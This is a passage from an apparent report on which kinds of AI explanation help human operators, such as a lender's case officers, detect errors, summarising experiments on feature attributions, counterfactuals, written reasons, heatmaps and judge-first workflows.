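Software finds a counterfactual by searching for an altered version of the applicant that gets the other result and differs as little as possible from the real one. An applicant usually has more than one counterfactual. This applicant would also pass with a debt ratio of 0.56, with 11 years of trading, or with two late payments and a debt ratio of 0.69. Which of these is the smallest change depends on how the software compares a late payment with a year of trading.

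Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's typical spread among all applicants and adding up the results. They measure spread by the median distance from the median, which a few extreme applicants cannot distort. Suppose the spreads are 0.15 for the debt ratio, 1 for late payments and 3 for years trading. Lowering the debt ratio by 0.24 then scores 0.24 / 0.15 = 1.6, removing two late payments scores 2, and adding eight years of trading scores about 2.7, so the change to the debt ratio is the smallest. If the debt ratio's spread were 0.10, that change would score 2.4, and removing two late payments would be the smallest change. Two lenders with the same formula could therefore give the same applicant different "smallest" changes if their applicant pools differ. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals where that would be more informative.

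The data for their grade-prediction network recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the first search for counterfactuals proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. After the researchers restricted race to the two real values, counterfactuals for black students included being white. That is useless as advice, but a committee would urgently want to know it, because it shows that the system's predictions depend on race.

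### Checking the inputs

Now suppose two of the three late payments belong to another firm with a similar name. The correct score is 0.45, and the system should have recommended approval.

The feature attribution is still exact, since the system did add 0.08 for the late payments it had on file. The counterfactual is also true. But neither involves checking the number three against the credit record it came from, so a case officer who studies both carefully could still refuse the loan.

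*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) shows that an explanation computed only from the inputs and the output contains no information beyond them. A perfectly rational decision-maker who already had both would gain nothing from it. Real people can benefit because they overlook things and have little time, but the explanation cannot reveal a mistake that can be detected only with information outside the inputs.

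The officer therefore needs the credit record next to the score, with the firm's name, registration number and payment dates. The explanations can still help the officer decide what to check. Correcting the late payments would reverse the recommendation, so they are worth a minute to check. An error of one year in the trading history would move the score by only 0.01. Wachter and colleagues also wanted counterfactuals to help people look for relevant inaccuracies in their own data.

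### Similar past cases and stated confidence

Similar past cases show an operator what happened with others like the current one. Software measures the distance between this case and stored ones and displays the closest. Guo and colleagues use both the nearest case for which the system gave the same output and the nearest for which it gave a different one. In a test with chest X-rays, they calculated how much an ideal decision-maker could learn from each kind of explanation alone about whether a patient had a disease. Both kinds of example were more informative than SHAP or LIME attributions, but all of them were far less informative than the patient's own data.

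This method is a poor fit for loans. Refused applicants have no repayment record, so many of the cases nearest to a high-risk applicant will have no outcome. The rest will be applicants an officer approved despite the score, perhaps for a good reason that isn't among the inputs. The mistaken late payments would also make the software retrieve the wrong cases.

A stated confidence shows how sure the system is. Many systems already calculate probabilities, so displaying it takes little extra work. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, derived one for a language model that judged factual claims. They calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities for the answers "true" and "false". Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when the two are equally likely.

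Such a figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs with a stated confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Checking this takes hundreds of outcomes, so this is a job for the committee or its analysts. The figure also needs a clear label. If 0.53 is a probability of default, 47 out of 100 such applicants would repay, but an officer could mistake it for the system's confidence in its recommendation. Like the other explanations, the figure would be the same even if the late payments on the applicant's record belonged to someone else.

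### Cited evidence and written explanations

Cited evidence shows where an output came from, so it suits outputs that a system draws from documents, such as an income figure or a summary of a contract. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of helping people check answers that a language model had taken from science articles. One group could open the whole article. Another saw three paragraphs that an ordinary search algorithm had picked because they shared the most relevant words with the answer. A third read an explanation written by a language model.

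Participants took an average of 46 seconds to judge an answer correctly with the article, 33 with the paragraphs and 25 with the written explanation. The group given the written explanation was fastest but also missed more of the wrong answers. The algorithm that extracts paragraphs uses the answer as part of its search, so when the answer is wrong, it searches for passages that resemble the error and may leave out the sentence that refutes it.

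To produce the written explanations, Irons and colleagues gave a language model the article and the answer and asked it to justify the answer. For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why they were wrong, and the researchers kept those texts. But the researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A company could easily make the same mistake by placing a text written to persuade under a heading such as "AI review".

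Organisations can prompt a language model for more useful explanations. Warren and colleagues had a model write one set of explanations supporting the system's verdict and another describing its uncertainty. For the second set, software first located passages where the evidence agreed or conflicted, and the language model then described how these affected the system's certainty. The researchers checked every text and edited some, which an organisation producing thousands a month could not do.

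A written explanation can answer almost any question in plain language, but it is another output that may be wrong. If the lender gave a language model only the recommendation and the applicant's file, the model might write a fluent paragraph about cash flow, which the formula doesn't use. It would be safer to give the model the three calculated shares, ask it only to put them into words, and have ordinary software check that the numbers in the text match those shares.

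### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld offer a general rule for choosing among all these. They argue that explanations help people make better decisions with AI mainly to the extent that they let people check whether the AI's answer is correct.

Their clearest example is a maze in which an AI system reports that a route to the exit exists. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the report or solve the maze themselves. If the system draws the route, the person can check it within seconds by following it with a finger, which is much easier than searching for a route.

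Small changes to the task can remove this benefit. A drawn route that runs through a wall does not prove that there is no other route, so the explanation can confirm that a route exists but not that none does. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the person needs the shortest route to each exit, not just to one. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, so a drawing of 90% of the route would still save most of the effort.

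The same format of explanation can be enough to verify one output but not another. Highlighted words in a reliable encyclopedia article can confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review cannot confirm that the review is favourable, because a damning conclusion may follow. Feature attributions mostly have the same limitation as the highlighted review. At best they expose a glaring fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. More often the system is wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one, so the attribution does not show whether the output is correct.

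As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published studies. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's output in five of them, and in each of those five, people and AI together did better than either alone. This was also true of three other tasks, but in those it was true even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the studies' results were already known. The five tasks, which included mazes and trivia questions, are also unlike most office work.

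Guo and colleagues argue that the rule is too narrow, because verifiability matters only when the explanation directly reveals the right answer. An explanation can also help by drawing attention to something in the file, or by warning that the system is unreliable so that people rely more on their own knowledge. For example, the officer can't use the late payments' share of +0.08 to verify the output, but it gives them a reason to open the credit record.

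The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Nobody can fully verify a loan recommendation on the day it is made, because repayment depends partly on future events. Fok and Weld acknowledge this limit for all predictions about human behaviour. But people can still verify parts of it. The officer can check whose late payments these are and whether the debt figure matches the accounts, and the committee can check whether the weights are reasonable. The lender should therefore prefer explanations that lead to something a person can look up.

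### Faithfulness and stability

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the system did. A correct total doesn't guarantee this, since an attribution that assigned the whole 0.22 to the debt ratio would also add up but would be false.

A developer can test an explanation's faithfulness by changing an input and comparing the system's response with the one the explanation implies. Setting the number of late payments to the average, which is one, lowers the score by 0.08. The attribution in the table implies exactly that change, whereas the one that attributes the score only to the debt ratio implies no change. LIME includes a systematic version of this test. It runs the system and its own simple formula on many altered copies of the case, squares the differences between their results, and adds them up, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. A total of zero means the formula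 matches the system perfectly on those copies.

For a written explanation, the tester changes the fact that the text gives as the reason and runs the system again. If the text blames late payments but removing them never affects the score, the text is unfaithful. (The written reasoning of AI agents is harder to test in this way.)

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. A correct route through a maze is useful even if the system found its answer by some other method. Faithfulness matters more than verifiability for a committee, because its members are judging the system and an unfaithful explanation misleads them about it. Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions on individual cases and suggest that explanations may be better suited to audits and debugging.

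EU law also supports giving faithful explanations of automated credit assessments. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerns a mobile phone operator that refused a customer a contract. The court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a legal news report, the credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied.

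Stability means that similar cases get similar explanations, and that the same case gets the same explanation each time. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes measuring it by cosine similarity, which treats each set of shares as an arrow and compares the directions. A value of 1 means the same direction. A second applicant, who differs from the first only in having traded for four years, has shares of +0.09, +0.08 and +0.04, and the similarity between the two applicants' explanations is 0.997. If a less stable method gave the second applicant +0.02, +0.05 and +0.14, which add up to the same score, the similarity would drop to about 0.65. The measure ignores size, so doubling every share would leave it unchanged.

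Pathak also compares methods with each other, using Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. If SHAP ranks three inputs with the debt ratio first and late payments second, and LIME swaps those two, then two of the three pairs of inputs are in the same order and one is reversed. Tau is then (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Low agreement is a reason to investigate, but high agreement doesn't establish faithfulness, because both methods could share a flaw. Pathak's framework is one independent researcher's proposal, with a single case study of a fraud detection system. The study describes a failed audit at an "explainability debt" score of 0.23, even though that was below its own limit of 0.25. The two measures are standard statistics and can be used without the rest of the framework.

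A more stable explanation is not always better. "Your application did not meet our criteria" is stable but doesn't tell the applicant why. If a system treats two similar applicants very differently, faithful explanations of the two decisions must differ too. Guo and colleagues criticise relying on faithfulness and robustness because neither shows that an explanation improves decisions. The lender can still use both to reject bad explanations before testing the rest with its officers.

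### What suits an officer and what suits a committee

A case officer has ten minutes for an application and can spend perhaps two of them on the system's reasons. The committee needs explanations it can tally or sample.

| Explanation | Officer with two minutes | Committee reviewing a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The two or three largest shares | Average size of each input's share, by applicant group |
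| Counterfactual | One, about an input the officer can check | How many refusals a change in one input would reverse |
| Similar past cases | Seldom, as comparing them takes too long | A few pairs of similar applicants with different results |
| Stated confidence | Only if calibrated and clearly labelled | Stated risk against actual defaults |
| Cited evidence | The record behind each large share | Spot checks of inputs against records |
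| Text by a language model | Only with the source beside it | A sample, checked against the real shares |

For the sole trader, the officer's screen could show the three shares, the counterfactual about late payments and a link to the credit record. If each check takes about as long as it did with the extracted paragraphs in Irons and colleagues' study, the officer has time for three checks in two minutes. Checks may well take longer here, because credit files may be slower to read than the popular science in that study.

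Dhar and colleagues match methods to roles in a similar way. They recommend counterfactuals for operators, auditors and the people affected, but list feature attribution only for developers and auditors. The power-plant operators in the EXPLAIN project, however, preferred feature attribution. Haag's meta-analysis found no significant difference between the main types of explanation in their effect on people's performance, so the lender shouldn't expect the type alone to determine whether officers catch errors.

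Averaging each input's shares across all the applicants the lender used to calculate its averages would give the committee three zeros, because the positive and negative shares cancel out exactly. Analysts should instead drop the plus and minus signs before averaging, or compare groups. For businesses that have traded for one year, for example, trading history adds 0.07 to the risk score compared with the average applicant. Committee members can then ask whether young businesses default often enough to justify that, and request the repayment figures for those the lender approved.

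## Whether explanations help operators catch errors

Researchers usually test whether explanations help by giving two groups the same AI outputs, adding explanations for one group, and comparing how many cases each gets right. Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in which people classified cases, some with explained AI and others with unexplained AI or no AI.

Participants who saw AI outputs with explanations did clearly better than those without any AI (standardised difference 0.52), but only slightly better than those who saw the outputs alone (0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). The explanations therefore added very little to the benefit of the outputs themselves.

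A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. This puts results from different tasks on one scale. Suppose the accuracy of the lender's case officers has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A difference of 0.52 would then mean 2.6 points, or 26 more correct decisions in 1,000, while a difference of 0.09 would mean four or five more.

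If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a difference of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person with explained AI scores higher than a randomly chosen person without AI about 64% of the time. At 0.09, a randomly chosen person with explanations scores higher than one without them about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected if explanations made no difference.

The lower end of the confidence interval, the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well, is almost zero. The result looks weaker still given the quality of the studies. The difference was 0.28 in studies that Haag rated as having a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in the low-risk studies, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Common weaknesses were that researchers reported poorly how they had allocated people to groups and that they dropped participants afterwards.

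The average was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. The small overall average also doesn't seem to result from large gains in some studies cancelling out large losses in others. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, the rest varied little more than they would by chance, and the average was still only 0.10.

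### Why accuracy is not the same as catching errors

Haag's measure is the share of all decisions that people got right. This can rise even when people catch fewer of the AI's errors. In the lender's example month, officers overrode 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 45 of the 900 right ones. Suppose explanations make them readier to accept whatever the system recommends:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
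|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 100) | 60 | 50 |
| Right recommendations overridden (of 900) | 45 | 27 |
| Wrong final decisions (of 1,000) | 85 | 77 |

The officers' accuracy rises from 91.5% to 92.3%, but ten more of the system's errors get through. The lender might accept that trade, but it could not tell its committee that explanations had improved oversight. Useful experiments therefore report results separately for right and wrong outputs. (Formal measures for this come later, with the methods for testing oversight.)

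Following the AI more often tends to improve results when the AI is better at the task than the person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found that this difference in ability matters. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

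Whether people or the AI performed better alone did make a difference. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classified 81% of bird images correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. When identifying fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

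Their newer meta-analysis seems more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, chose the studies and extracted the results, which produced a pool of 420 papers on generative AI by 26 October 2026. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). This time, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

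That finding does not overturn Haag's. The three researchers compared separate experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so an experiment with explanations may have used a better system. They also measured gains against people who had no AI. They call this part of their analysis exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the agents' work.

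### Written reasons for rejecting a start-up

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators screened entries to a health equity challenge run by MIT Solve, a platform that holds competitions for social enterprises. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 entries should go through to the next round.

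The experiment had three conditions. Evaluators read the entry without AI help, with a recommendation from OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to pass or fail it, or with both the recommendation and a written reason for it. The researchers call these reasons "narratives" because they are plausible justifications and do not describe how the model reached its recommendation.

Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject an entry. They also made better selections than people working alone, as measured by experts' separate ratings of the entries, whether or not the AI gave written reasons. The written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's recommendations but did not further improve their selections.

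The most worrying figures concern good entries that the AI wrongly recommended rejecting. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reported them in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. Evaluators overrode the AI about 80% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, but only 40% of the time when they also saw a written reason. The share of these good entries that they rejected therefore rose from 20% to 60%. The experiment used only 48 entries, so there may have been few such cases, which would explain why average quality hardly changed. These cases still matter to an organisation that wants people to catch the AI's mistakes.

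*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues on the same experiment, separated objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, from subjective ones, which call for personal judgement. Adding a reason made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed the AI on objective criteria, but they followed it 12 percentage points more often on subjective ones. Evaluators can check a factual claim against the application, but have little to check a fluent paragraph of opinion against.

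The researchers also tracked evaluators' mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override the recommendation, particularly if the AI had given a reason. Closer reading may have helped them spot weak reasons, but evaluators who already disagreed with the AI may also have clicked more to find support for their view.

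Expertise offered no visible protection, as the 72 experts responded to the reasons much as the 156 community volunteers did. However, the researchers counted MIT Solve staff, sponsors and reviewers as experts, and some of them may not have known much about health.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results from a different kind of explanation. In two experiments, people did tasks from their own jobs. Everyone saw the AI's score for an image, and half also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the score.

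In the first experiment, workers at a Siemens electronics factory each had 35 minutes to check 200 images for defects such as missing or wrong components. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States each had the same time to check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
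| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rate on images with a defect or lesion and the success rate on images without one. A worker therefore can't score well by approving everything when most products are fine.

In the factory study, workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones. They let through about 3% of the AI's errors, compared with 14% without heatmaps. Almost three quarters of them did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers took about five seconds per image with or without heatmaps.

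Heatmaps also made radiologists more accurate, but did not help them catch more of the AI's errors. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. They were more accurate because they followed more of its correct predictions. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, but the heatmap group raised fewer false alarms, which matters because a false alarm can send a healthy patient for more tests. A hospital committee that looked only at balanced accuracy would probably conclude, wrongly, that heatmaps had helped its radiologists spot the AI's mistakes.

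### What was different in the factory

The factory workers' expertise in this exact task must have helped, but expertise alone cannot explain the difference, because the radiologists were experts too.

The time available cannot either. The factory workers had about ten seconds per image, while the radiologists had 42 seconds and used about eleven. More time would not have helped the radiologists unless they had a way to use it.

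A more plausible explanation is how easily people could check what the heatmap showed. Every factory worker had a reference picture of a faultless product. If the heatmap marked a spot on the circuit board, the worker could look at the same spot in the picture and see whether a component was missing. If the AI had mistaken dust for a defect, the heatmap would show the worker where the dust was. Workers without heatmaps also had the picture, but had to compare the whole board with it.

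A heatmap on an X-ray draws the radiologist's attention to a shadow. The radiologist must still judge whether the shadow is a lesion, and the colouring may make it look more suspicious. MIT Solve's evaluators had a similar problem with subjective criteria, because the written reason gave them an argument they could not check by looking up a fact.

This fits Fok and Weld's rule that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the answer. It also fits a cost-benefit account of overreliance by Vasconcelos and colleagues. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) summarises that account as saying that explanations reduce overreliance if they make the AI's advice easier to check. However, none of these experiments randomly assigned people to easy and hard checks, and the factory, the hospital and the competition differed in many other ways, including how obvious the AI's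 errors were.

### Two experiments with car prices

Two experiments from 2026 looked separately at right and wrong advice. Both asked people without professional knowledge to judge the prices of used cars.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people 16 car listings each, with photographs and technical details. Participants decided whether each price was reasonable or too high, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. According to three car experts, the advice was right for 75% of the listings. Half the participants also saw a written explanation. Independently of this, half saw "decomposed" advice, which gave the AI's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, as well as its overall verdict.

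Across all four groups, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two in three overrides introduced an error. However, the AI gave right advice three times as often as wrong advice. Participants overrode 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not much.

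| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Decomposed advice | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice with explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Decomposed advice with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The group with the most information made the most correct decisions but caught the fewest errors. Explanations made people significantly more likely to follow correct advice, but had no detectable effect on how often they overrode incorrect advice. With decomposed advice, people overrode both correct and incorrect advice less often. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, eight percentage points more than the best group.

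When the AI's two partial verdicts agreed, showing them reduced how often participants overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. Participants apparently took the agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether its partial verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict did not change what people did.

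The lender could create the same problem by displaying two green ticks when its system reaches the same result from an applicant's payslips and bank statements. Before adding the ticks, it should check past cases to see whether recommendations are more likely to be right when the two results agree.

In the other experiment, reported in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their first judgement after seeing the AI's recommendation, and about half of them also saw feature attributions calculated with SHAP. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI, normally 98% accurate, was right only half the time. On average, participants gave up a right answer to follow a wrong recommendation for about one of the twelve cars, and corrected a wrong answer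 with the AI's help less often.

The main aim was to find out why explanations might mislead people. Participants rated how transparent the AI seemed, how competent they thought it was, and how far they held it responsible for the result. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that connected these ratings with how often people adopted wrong recommendations. The effects of perceived transparency pulled in opposite directions:

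- Directly, it went with adopting fewer wrong recommendations (−0.255).
- People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent, and for that reason adopted more wrong recommendations (+0.211).
- They also gave it more responsibility for the result, which again went with adopting more wrong recommendations (+0.217).

These effects add up to +0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent adopted more wrong advice overall. The second and third effects suggest that a case officer might check less after reading an explanation because the system seems competent and the decision feels less like the officer's own.

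The experiment offers a plausible account of how explanations mislead people, but does not establish that these explanations misled the participants. It randomised who saw explanations, but not who felt that the AI was competent or responsible. People who are inclined to accept advice may give high ratings on everything. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and adopting wrong recommendations was also only about 0.1, which could be due to chance in a group of 200.

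### Explanations beside the evidence

Participants in both car experiments had little means of checking the AI's advice. Warren and colleagues showed 208 participants eight factual claims with an AI system's verdict on each, and half of the verdicts were right. Participants could also check two documents with relevant evidence, which were one click away on the same screen. For each claim, they could use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

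Participants used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, so they distinguished between the two much better than the car buyers did. Explanations made little difference. Participants used 36% of the wrong verdicts when they had no explanation, 39% when the explanation supported the verdict, and 32% when it described the AI's uncertainty. These differences could be due to chance.

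Participants did rate both kinds of written explanation as more helpful than none, even though neither made a measurable difference to their decisions.

The explanations did make participants less likely to open all the evidence. Without explanations, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. Opening less of the evidence did no measurable harm here, perhaps because people still looked at the documents when an explanation seemed weak. But in a study by Irons and colleagues, people missed more wrong answers when they were given a written explanation instead of the source article. If the lender adds written explanations, it should monitor how often officers still open the credit record.

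Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. The people most likely to accept a wrong output were therefore also the least likely to look at the documents that could have shown it was wrong.

Average results can also hide opposite effects on different people. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual outputs reduced overreliance among people with a low "need for cognition" (those who do not much enjoy effortful thinking) but increased it among people with a high need for cognition. Even thoughtful officers may therefore be misled by a persuasive explanation.

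### When an explanation points to gender

An explanation can make people override an AI system more often without making them better at judging when to do so. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked participants to decide from short biographies whether people were professors or teachers. An AI system recommended an answer, and its errors followed gender stereotypes, such as mistaking a female professor for a teacher.

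The researchers trained two versions of the system, one that relied on gendered words and one that relied on words relevant to the job. Both gave the same recommendations, so the two groups of participants differed only in which words they saw highlighted. A third group saw no highlighting.

No group was more accurate than the others or better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. But the highlighted words changed which recommendations people overrode. Those who saw gendered words rated the system as less fair, and McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that they overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often. They moved more women into the "professor" category, whether or not the women were professors. Those who saw job-related words left more of the stereotyped errors uncorrected.

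Error rates for men and women became more equal in the first case and less equal in the second. People in the first group had reacted to the highlighted words and shifted errors between men and women, but a committee looking at their results might conclude that its staff were finding and correcting biased outputs. Highlighting job-related words is just as troubling, because it made equally biased recommendations look neutral.

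The lender could run into both problems. If an explanation includes an applicant's postcode, officers may suspect discrimination and approve applications that they should refuse. If the system instead uses several ordinary inputs that together have the same effect as the postcode, the explanation gives officers no reason to suspect discrimination.

### What these experiments leave out

Defenders of explanations can fairly object that most of these tests are unlike real work. The two car experiments took about 15 minutes, and participants never learned whether they had been right. A case officer who sees explanations every day for a year might learn which ones tend to accompany mistakes. Many studies also use online crowdworkers, who benefited less from AI help than other participants did in *AutoAnalysis*, so the results may understate what professionals can gain.

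The Siemens experiment supports this objection, but the results for radiologists and start-up evaluators weaken it. These participants were doing real or realistic work, and many had relevant experience, yet explanations still didn't help them catch more errors. Long-term studies could show whether months of practice and feedback would change that.

Another objection is that accuracy is the wrong measure. Haag acknowledges that the meta-analysis does not cover decision time, mental effort, well-founded trust or learning. It also leaves out studies in which people saw explanations only after a task, to help them with the next one.

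There is some evidence that explanations can teach people about their own limits. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents had to predict flat prices, and 200 finance and insurance professionals had to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. Both groups could make the prediction themselves or hand it to an AI system without seeing its answer first. Beforehand, some participants saw charts and examples of how the AI generally used each piece of information.

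Those participants judged their own ability more accurately, handed more tasks to the AI and chose those tasks better. The effect appeared mainly when the AI's approach differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. A loan officer who learns that the system gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new customer might realise that their own judgement of new customers is unreliable. This benefits professionals, but it came from an overview of the system that participants saw before they started work. The overview helped them decide when to leave a task to the AI, which is different from finding mistakes in its answers.

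People can also learn false ideas from incorrect explanations. Spitzer and colleagues asked 160 people to identify architectural styles with an AI's help. Participants who got correct advice with incorrect explanations did worse than others, both while using the AI and when they later did the task alone. Language models pose this risk because they can give a right answer and a wrong reason for it. At the lender, an officer could approve the right loans for months while forming a false idea of what makes a business risky, and nobody would notice from the approval figures.

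Explanations may also serve people other than the operator. A refused applicant needs one to challenge the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice has upheld a right to one. A committee may want to know that a hiring system relies on gendered words, even if a recruiter can't use that fact to identify which recommendations are wrong. These are good reasons to produce explanations, but weaker reasons to show them to an operator who is about to decide, since applicants and committees can read them afterwards. The experiments did not test whether explanations help people contest decisions or help committees find faults.

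### When an explanation is worth showing

The case for using explanations to help operators catch errors is strongest when the explanation leads to a quick check against something outside the AI system, as the late payments did for the sole trader.

The operator must also be able to recognise the error when they check the source. The Siemens workers had a reference picture for this, and a case officer could use the registration number on the credit record.

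The explanation itself has to be right, and it should not include reassuring signs, such as the two green ticks, that have nothing to do with whether the output is correct.

Sometimes an explanation will only make officers accept more recommendations. It may still be worth showing for cases where the system is better than the officers, because they will reverse fewer good recommendations. It will probably do harm where the officers are better, for example with seasonal income. The lender could show the explanation only where the system is better. Either way, it should tell the committee that the explanation is there to reduce unnecessary overrides, and find another way to catch the system's errors, such as asking officers for their own judgement first.

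The lender can find out which of these effects an explanation has by running a comparison like the one suggested for the new screen. If the explanation doesn't help, the lender can take it off the officers' screen and keep it in the decision record for applicants and the committee. The record should then state that the officer did not see the explanation, so that nobody mistakes it for the officer's reason.

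## Arranging how operators decide and intervene

After choosing its explanations, the lender has to decide when case officers see the system's recommendation. It could appear as soon as they open an application, after they have recorded their own view, or only when they ask for it. The lender could also omit the recommendation and show only the evidence for and against a loan. Whichever it chooses, officers need practical ways to act on their doubts, and enough time and reason to use them.

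### Judging before seeing the recommendation

In a judge-first workflow, operators record a decision before seeing the AI output, then keep or change that decision. This is meant to prevent anchoring, where people start from the first opinion they see and adjust it too little.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in two online experiments with members of the public. Participants read witness statements about a crime and rated how likely the defendant was to be guilty. They also saw a rating from a supposed AI system, which contradicted the statements in a third of the cases. One group gave their rating before seeing the system's, and the other gave it afterwards.

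In the first experiment, 150 people each judged three cases, choosing a low, medium or high probability of guilt. When the system was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its rating were correct, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first. The judge-first group then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43% of them gave the right answer at this step, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases each and clearer statements, had a similar result. After seeing the wrong ratings, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the others got all three affected cases right.

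In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people chose the system's wrong rating when they had to confirm or modify it, while 67 chose "medium". Similarly, a loan officer who sees an unexpected recommendation to refuse might approve a smaller loan. A committee that counted only the wrong recommendations officers accepted would miss such cases.

Other experiments have had more favourable results. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. They were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's.

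Trials with doctors have tested when to start using AI on harder problems. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. One group could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other first wrote down their diagnoses and next steps using ordinary reference sources, then pasted them into the system, which compared them with its own.

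Doctors who made their own judgement first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not reliably different from 82%. However, they did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored higher than either group (the paper gives 90% in one place and 87% in another), so doctors usually gained by following it. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether judging first would have protected doctors from it.

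*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports similar results for kidney disease. Doctors with AI help had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without it, and they rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. Here too, the AI alone did far better than either group, at 77.1%.

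The AI can be anchored as well. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. The lender should therefore have its system calculate a recommendation before it receives the officer's decision, because the system's second opinion may otherwise partly repeat the officer's.

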